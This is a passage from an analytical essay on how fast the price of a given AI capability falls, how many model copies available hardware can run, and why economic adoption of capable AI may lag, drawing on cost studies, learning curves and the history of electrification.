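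where s is the model's score and t is time in years. The term in s allows for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%, so the last few points are harder to gain. The coefficient d gives the change in price at a constant score. If d is −1.6, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.6, or about five, each year.

Gundlach and colleagues exclude from their main results any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a careful buyer would ignore it. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, AIME here means a set of mock mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them.

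| Test | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | No estimate |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Most of the support for this range comes from the science and mathematics tests. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise. When the analysis also includes the models that a careful buyer would ignore, the three factors drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

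In Epoch AI's token series, prices fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models per test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the token series does not account for reasoning models and is probably more exposed than most to developers training for the tests.

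Token prices can also understate progress. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to get the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost almost three times as much as o4-mini's. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

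*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Epoch AI published in September 2026, also counts the tokens each model uses. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report covers five tests of mathematics, science and games, and assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score. The price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

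In one of the report's examples, the price fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family cost about 30 cents per question to get 81.25% of GPQA Diamond right. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. The average also varies by subject, from roughly 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

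### New abilities get cheaper fastest

The rate also depends on how new the ability is. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Emberson and Roodman's finding that the price of reaching a given test score falls by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would divide the price by about 75 and 5, respectively. The slowdown is clear in only three of the five tests.

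Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they sorted models by score. The price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they didn't test this explanation.

### An index of the whole market

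Some buyers do not choose the cheapest model that meets their needs. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models, including many that cost more than similarly capable alternatives. He combined scores from 64 tests into one capability score for each model and estimated monthly price changes at constant capability.

From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main index fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly. The fall came entirely from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and releases in two months accounted for half of it. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

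Zhu's index follows the whole market, which explains only part of the gap between a 1.7-fold fall and a 13-fold one. He also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and found that its price fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year. He points out that the faster estimates cover other periods and thresholds. His index also measures price per token, so it misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

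Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but failed. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, included a result that he withdrew in November. In the revised version, one series falls and two rise, but each is too uncertain to rule out a move in either direction. He had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

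His checks on the capability scale matter for all of these series. Six of the tests behind the scale behaved differently for newer models, possibly because developers had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate of the price decline from 40% a year to about 29%, and the new interval included a price rise. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the ranking.

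### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into hardware, competition, and everything else. They assumed that hardware costs fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. They also assumed that companies sell open-weight models at close to cost, since anyone with the chips can undercut them, so a faster fall in the price of other models suggests shrinking profit margins. For each test, the following factors multiply to give the total fall.

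| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The competition row is the least certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely.

"Better models and software" covers several changes. One is distillation, in which a strong model writes worked solutions and a smaller, cheaper model trains on them. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Serving has also become more efficient. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

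These causes are often hard to separate in a single price cut. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits more efficient serving, which GPT-5.6 had helped to achieve. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Both are plausible, since efficiency lets a company afford a price cut and competition gives it a reason to pass the savings on.

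Because of distillation, the price of a given benchmark score may have fallen further than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model could therefore match a large one's score but fail more often on unfamiliar work. Models below some minimum size probably also can't be good general agents, however well developers train them.

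### The price of the best

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the top-scoring model on each test, and found that the cost of running it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending, although the effect was much smaller on the other two tests. Each test had only five to seven record holders, so the rates are only rough estimates.

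A company's AI bill depends on how much AI it uses as well as on the price. In an example from IMD (2026), the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to 10 cents, but a job that used to need one unit now needs 50, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had used up its AI budget for the year in four months, after a coding tool spread to 5,000 engineers. This is evidence of heavy use, not of a change in the price of any particular ability.

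### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the price of the best AI ability compares with human wages. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but so have the size of the models and the number of tokens they use. Ord argued that some of the growth in time horizons might come from spending that no ordinary customer would accept.

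He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the number of hours that task takes a person. If an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

METR's total spending on each model was no use for this purpose. METR keeps a model running until its performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far beyond that point to be sure. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as it spends more. Write H(x) for the horizon that a model reaches by spending x dollars per task. Its hourly cost at that point is

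x / H(x).

At first, extra spending usually lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. Later it lengthens the horizon less than proportionally, and the hourly cost rises. Ord calls the point of lowest hourly cost the sweet spot, where 1% more spending gives a 1% longer horizon. He also marks a saturation point, where a 1% longer horizon takes 10% more spending, though he admits that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

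| Worker | Hourly cost at best | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Not given | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The second task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much, while an engineer's fee would rise only in proportion to the time.

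On the longest tasks it can manage, at its full horizon, o3 costs $525 per attempt at a task an engineer would do for $180. Half of its attempts fail, so by the earlier formula c/p each solved task costs $1,050, before anyone checks the work. At its sweet spot, on shorter tasks, o3 costs $80 per hour of solved work, which is less than the engineer costs.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, which would mean practical uses fall further behind METR's headline trend.

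Ord had serious doubts about the data. The OpenAI models looked surprisingly expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI, and METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model. He thought the true costs could be several times lower. If they were a third of the charted ones, o3's $350 an hour would be about $117, just below the engineer's rate. A METR chart that measures tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which supports his suspicion. He also had data on only a few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. The evidence for an exponential rise is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a single model's hourly cost climbs steeply near its limit.

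### Two replies

Epoch AI's February 2026 article is mainly a reply to a different essay by Ord, on reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that produces reasoning models. Ord had estimated that it would take about 10,000 times more of this training to match the benefit of using 100 times more computation when running a model. Epoch AI thought his estimate was based on too little data.

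Epoch AI responds only in passing to Ord's essay about METR's costs. It objects that every model Ord considered was among the best available when it came out, so his analysis can't show how cheap the same ability later becomes. It imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic program, but only for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, the job would cost $2,000 after two years.

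The objection is correct, but it doesn't contradict Ord's statement that people would need to wait for the costs to come down. Ord was describing the price when an ability first appears, and Epoch AI was describing how that price changes afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model's costs may rise. The model may use more compute on the same task, or it may do larger tasks that would also cost more to give to a person. Suppose an AI does a one-hour task for $12, while an engineer charges $120. If a later model does a ten-hour task for $120, its cost has risen tenfold but is still a tenth of the engineer's $1,200. If the ten-hour task instead costs $600, the model costs half as much as the engineer, and its advantage has shrunk.

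Ord's hourly cost already accounts for this because it divides cost by the length of the task, so longer tasks alone wouldn't raise it. The distinction is a bigger problem for arguments based on total spending or token counts. Analysts of METR's data still disagree about whether the hourly cost at the frontier has been rising.

### From first demonstration to an affordable price

If the price of a fixed ability falls by the same factor r every year, a simple formula gives the wait. Let c₀ be the price at the first demonstration and c* the price that buyers will accept. After t years the price is c₀ / rᵗ. Setting this equal to c* and solving for t gives

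t = ln(c₀ / c*) / ln(r).

The larger o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,560 per task, 912 times the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people. If the price fell fivefold each year, it would reach $5 in ln(912) / ln(5) years, or about 4.2 years. The second column of results below starts from the smaller run, which cost $26 per task.

| Yearly fall | From $4,560 to $5 | From $26 to $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
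| 1.7 times (Zhu's main index) | 13.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 5 times | 4.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 13 times | 2.7 years | 0.6 years |

The price actually fell much faster at first. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro slightly beat the larger run's score at $11.64 per task. By the formula, reaching that price would have taken 2.6 years if prices fell tenfold a year, or 3.7 years if they fell fivefold. At the same rates, the fall from $11.64 to $5 would take another four to six months.

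The formula predicted too slow a fall in price, probably for three reasons. Nearly all of the larger run's cost went to the last 12 tasks, so the starting price c₀ was unusually high. Puzzles of this kind are also easy to train for. Finally, the price of a new ability falls fastest in its first months, whereas the formula assumes a constant rate.

Suppose the quarterly fall in price slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays at 32%, in line with Emberson and Roodman's averages. The price then falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, and reaches $5 after about 2.6 years. That is almost the same time as at a constant 13-fold fall a year, but most of the fall comes early. The first-year fall is still much smaller than the 390-fold fall that ARC Prize reported.

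An error in the starting price changes the wait much less than an error in r, the yearly rate at which prices fall. One estimate puts the larger run at $34,200 per task instead of $4,560. Using that figure adds only 1.3 years if prices fall fivefold a year, and 0.9 years if they fall tenfold. If prices stop falling before they reach the target, they never reach it.

Under the formula, Ord and Epoch AI could both be right. Suppose the cost of the best new ability, relative to what a person would charge, triples each year, and every ability then gets ten times cheaper a year. Each year's new ability takes almost six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. With an 18-fold rise and a fivefold fall, it takes about 1.8 years longer. In both cases every ability eventually becomes cheap, but the gap between what is possible and what is affordable keeps growing. If costs rise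 only because the tasks are larger, what a person would charge rises too, and the wait stays the same.

### Learning curves

The delay formula treats price as a function of time. Engineers often use a different rule, in which the price depends on how much an industry has produced. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. The general version, now called Wright's law, is

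C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b),

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20% fall, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

If a product's price falls 20% with each doubling of total output, a tenfold fall takes ln(10) / −ln(0.8), or about 10.3 doublings, so total output has to grow about 1,300-fold. That is easy for a product that starts in tiny numbers and much harder for one that is already common. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% per doubling for decades.

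Learning curves have a fairly good record as forecasts. In 2013, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested several rules on data for 62 technologies, using the earlier years to predict the later ones. Wright's law did best, but a steady exponential fall over time did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because output often grows exponentially too. If output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year.

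Ignoring these trends has led to large forecasting errors. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer compared thousands of projections from energy models with the actual cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. On average, the projections had the cost falling by 2.6% a year, but it fell by about 15% a year. Experience doesn't always lower costs, though. Nuclear power stations in the United States became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Collections of price records also favour technologies that succeeded.

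AI has become cheaper much faster than these technologies did. The yearly rates are from Emberson and Roodman's report, as given by Pplware, and the last column converts them into the time a tenfold fall in price would take.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05 times | 47 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 times | 16 years |
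| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 times | 5.6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 times | 3.8 years |
| AI at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 times | 11 months |

Emberson and Roodman warn that the comparison is uneven. The other rows follow market prices of fairly uniform products, while the AI row is based on test scores and the assumption that a buyer constantly switches models. The AI row also covers only about three years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes prices falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but notes that the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

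Wright's law can't explain a fall this fast with ordinary numbers. If total AI output grew tenfold every year and the price fell 20% with each doubling of that total, the price would only about halve each year. For the price to fall tenfold each year, it would have to fall 50% with each doubling, or total output would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year.

One reason is that AI companies replace old models with smaller ones that do the same work, whereas an aircraft factory gets better at building one design. This fits Zhu's index, in which prices of models already on sale barely moved in the months when the index fell most, and nearly all of the change came from new models. The fall in prices therefore depends heavily on research, which may not speed up just because customers send more questions.

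It also isn't clear what to count as output. Tokens, chips and solved tasks are all possible units, and each would give a different curve. Prices can differ from costs too, for example when chips are scarce. Chips may well follow a learning curve, but their improvement of 1.4 times a year explains only a small part of the fall. If developers could no longer shrink models or shorten their reasoning, and savings came only from chips, a fall as large as the one from $4,560 to $5 would take about 19 years.

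## What stands between capable systems and everyday use

ENIAC was a general-purpose computer that only a small group of specialists could use. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people have already used ChatGPT, while researchers still disagree about whether it or any other AI system is generally intelligent.

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The weekly total is about one person in seven worldwide and twelve times the November 2023 figure in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The number of paying customers is about twice the 50 million OpenAI reported in February, but the February figure left out more than nine million business users. With them included, the share of users who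 pay rose from roughly 6.5% to a little over 8%.

Fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI. The share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Both figures come from the same Census Bureau question, and a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI.

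These numbers are weak evidence of generality. Facebook also has more than a billion users, and it isn't generally intelligent. Many people use ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks. OpenAI claims that it handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, although The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company hasn't explained the comparison. A system could answer all of those queries and still be unable to do an accountant's job. A system that could do that job might need far more computing power than is available.

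### How many copies could run

The usual argument that the first AGI wouldn't be scarce is that its developer could run it on the chips used to train it. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips several months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the same chips could then run millions of copies.

The arithmetic is simple if we ignore some details. A model with N parameters needs about 6N calculations to learn from one token and about 2N to generate one. Training it on D tokens therefore takes 6ND calculations. If the same chips then run the model for as long as the training took, they can generate

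6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Whatever the model's size, the same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the chips' daily output would equal the thinking of about 1.9 million people. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real number could be several times lower, though still large.

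The argument depends on the model needing about as many tokens as a person to do the same work. The o3 preview used 57 million tokens for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in its larger run. At that rate, 450 billion tokens a day would cover about 7,900 puzzles. A person who takes 30 seconds per puzzle could attempt 960 in eight hours, so the whole cluster would do the work of about eight people. If the first AGI reaches its level by making a thousand attempts at each task, it will be very scarce.

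In 2025, Epoch AI made a similar calculation for a real company. It estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" with GPT-5, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate. It inferred from press reports that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could do about 10^25 calculations a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. It made a second estimate from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus use by developers, came to around 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

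It then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. The results below include a third method, which Epoch AI says some earlier estimates used.

| Basis for comparison | Needed for one worker per day | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
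| Computing power of a human brain | About 10^20 calculations | About 100,000 |

The median of 7 million is within the range from METR's tasks, which seem the better guide because GPT-5 actually did them. Epoch AI says the brain-based figure of 100,000 is about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only about 70 times as large.

These digital workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, so 7 million of them can't replace 7 million employees. OpenAI would also have had to take computing power away from its existing users to give the workers other tasks, because ChatGPT's traffic alone accounted for most of the 19 trillion tokens.

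Li and Bye (2026) made a newer, worldwide estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, they calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, could be supplied. They then calculated the number of agents using benchmarks of how fast chips serve models and estimates of the hourly cost of running an agent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

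An agent that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, so these agents would work as many hours as 139 to 718 million people on a 40-hour week. The estimate describes what the hardware could support, but developers also need chips for research and training, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware out of use.

The two estimates are not very consistent. In the first, each H100-equivalent supports about 15 digital workers. According to Epoch AI, the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to support about 290 million workers at that rate. The second estimate includes two more years of rapidly growing chip production but gives a similar number of workers, so its figure for hardware per agent must be much higher. That is plausible, since agents often keep a long history in memory, but the first estimate is also uncertain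 enough to explain the difference.

*AI 2027* assumes rapid improvements in efficiency. In its *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on only 6% of the company's computing power.

But the first company to build an AGI couldn't use all the world's chips. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so either would have to outbid other customers to get much more.

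### Will there be enough computing power?

Global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity to run agents has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips also have more memory and move data faster, which helps agents with long histories more than a count of calculations suggests.

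There are reasons to be cautious about the higher figure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same estimate, reports that a GB300 running the open model Kimi K3 reached only about half the speed that Epoch AI's method predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the last generation of Nvidia chips was an unusually large improvement.

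Demand seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens people want at current prices grows about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold. The supply estimate is the number of tokens per second that Nvidia's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The demand estimate, 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as employees at Meta or Apple.

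Let S be the supply and D the demand today. If the growth rates stay the same, demand will catch up with supply after

t = ln(S / D) / ln(10 / 3.4) years.

The answer depends on how much text a model has to read before it responds, because longer requests take more computation and memory. Each request in the table produces 1,000 tokens of output.

| Tokens read per request | Supply per second | Wait at low demand | Wait at high demand |
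| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The supply figures are for the end of 2025, so the shorter waits would already be over. The figures leave out older chips and other companies' chips, which make up about 60% of the world's computing capacity. Even so, agents tend to make long requests, so a shortage would probably affect them before people asking a chatbot for a recipe.

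Token counts can exaggerate how much computing AI agents need. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text the models had already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing this text costs much less than processing it again, but storing it takes up memory. The memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. The four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they can't get much more by outbidding other industries.

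In a shortage, the best models would become more expensive, and many ordinary users would switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best. Such a shortage could delay the use of an AGI for years, but the delay would not be evidence that the AGI lacked any ability.

### Work that isn't worth automating

Even if enough copies can run, a firm has little reason to use them unless they save money. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save on tasks they could do. At the prices of the time, only 23% of the wages paid for such tasks were worth replacing, or about 0.4% of all wages outside farming.

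Their best-known example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera could take over the checking, but it would save only

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year,

which was far less than the cost of a system. Most of that cost was fixed, because engineers had to collect images and train a model for each task. If a system costs $100,000 a year, a bakery needs about 35 bakers to break even. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected large firms to automate first, along with companies that could sell one system to many bakeries.

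This result is now mostly of historical interest, because a baker can photograph a bag of flour and ask a general model about it without paying anyone to train a model. Generality makes automation cheaper because one model serves thousands of tasks that would each have been too small to justify their own system. But the bakery still might not save any money. Six per cent of five people's time is less than a third of one job, so the owner can't employ one fewer baker.

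Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, considers the same problem for a whole economy. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and

work done = human labour + computing used / α,

where α is the amount of computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If no computer can do a certain task, its α is infinite. AGI arrives when α is finite for every task, however large it may be. Restrepo says explicitly that this makes automation feasible but not necessarily practical. The invented system at $10,000 an hour could therefore be an AGI in his sense.

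People keep some value in this economy because computing power is scarce. Suppose it takes 100 units of computing to replace an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit could produce 50 cents' worth of something else. An hour of nursing then saves $50 of computing, so employers will pay up to $50 for it. In the long run the wage is

W = A × α,

where A is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. If an accountant's hour takes only ten units to replace, the accountant earns $5.

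Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, which has to grow for the economy to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which doesn't and might include theatre or fine dining. In this account, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may also continue to do some of it. Computers may never take over some accessory work, because there are already enough people to do it and the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

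Output then grows with computing power while wages stay roughly constant, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. Total wages are still no lower than they were before AGI. Restrepo reasons that some workers could otherwise set up an economy without AGI and earn what they used to. He concedes that the argument fails if machines and people compete for something in fixed supply, such as land.

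An expensive AGI causes less disruption in this model than a cheap one. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate the tasks with the lowest α first, and each worker's wage grows most of the time but falls temporarily when computers take over one of their tasks. If technology is the main constraint, the computing power is already available when someone works out how to automate a task, and wages for that task can drop suddenly.

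The economy in which workers earn almost none of the total income may also be some way off. Restrepo compares the computing power of the world's computers with that of its human brains, each of which might do between 10^15 and 10^18 calculations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion brains would do 8 × 10^24 calculations a second, about 200 times as many as 20 million H100-equivalents. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year from that level, it would match the brains in about four and a half years, or ten years at the higher figure. This assumes that an AGI would need as much computing power as a brain, and nobody knows whether it would.

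The model's largest omission is probably the delay before firms adopt computers. In the model, firms switch as soon as doing so saves money, but real firms first have to find out that it would, change how they work and persuade people to go along with it.

### Rebuilding the factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how long such changes can take. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

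A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors, and had to stop a whole line when part of the shaft needed repair. Many of the first owners to install electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but left the layout as it was.

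The larger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order that suited the work, in single-storey buildings that were lighter and cheaper to build. They could also switch off idle machines. But an owner with a serviceable old factory had little reason to knock it down, and architects and managers had to learn the new methods. David found that productivity in American manufacturing accelerated in the 1920s, forty years after the first power stations, and that the growth of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

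Cost mattered too, because electricity became cheaper relative to other inputs during those years. Still, the motor of 1900 could do nearly everything that factories used motors for in the 1920s, and owners benefited little from it because of their old buildings.

An AI agent may be able to choose the right product before it has a way to buy it. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that act without waiting for a prompt. A dot can buy something on a website only if it can log in and pay, so OpenAI added a way to use stored passwords and built a payment service with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The user has to confirm each payment, and by early December the service worked only for subscribers in the United States, according to Mediasat.

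Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies generally spread faster. The delay was more than a century for steamships and less than ten years for the internet.

A country may also adopt a technology without using it much. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling further behind in how heavily they used them. Adopting a technology early therefore doesn't guarantee a large economic effect.

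Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slower change in how people and institutions work, which they expect to take decades. They think AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because users need evidence that it is safe and can get some of that evidence only by using it. The slow progress of driverless cars supports this.

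Another example is a tool that Epic, which sells software for hospital records, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers tried it on hospital patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Doctors would have been right to wait before using it, so slow adoption can be a sign that a system lacks an ability, and not just a delay in using an ability it has.

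People can also misjudge whether a tool is helping them. Salman and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they had expected the tools to save time. A later study suggested that newer tools made programmers faster, but its measurements were too unreliable to establish by how much. A firm that gives its staff a capable model may need months to find out which tasks to use it for.

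### Is AI spreading faster?

By number of users, AI is spreading much faster than these precedents. ChatGPT took less than four years to reach a billion weekly users, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

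Comparing how quickly AI and older technologies spread isn't entirely fair to the older ones. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, and a family in 1985 had to spend a month's wages or more on a computer, but anyone with a phone can try ChatGPT for free. Much of the delay that Comin and Hobijn measured came from building railways, telephone lines and power stations, while AI companies could use networks already built for earlier technologies.

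Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI. A survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, a faster spread than that of early personal computers. But the answers implied that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which is less than an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

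Firms have since begun to use AI more heavily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of large organisations said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Between February and August, token use by agents on OpenRouter grew 14-fold, while token use by people grew 2.8-fold. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers are probably keener on AI than most.

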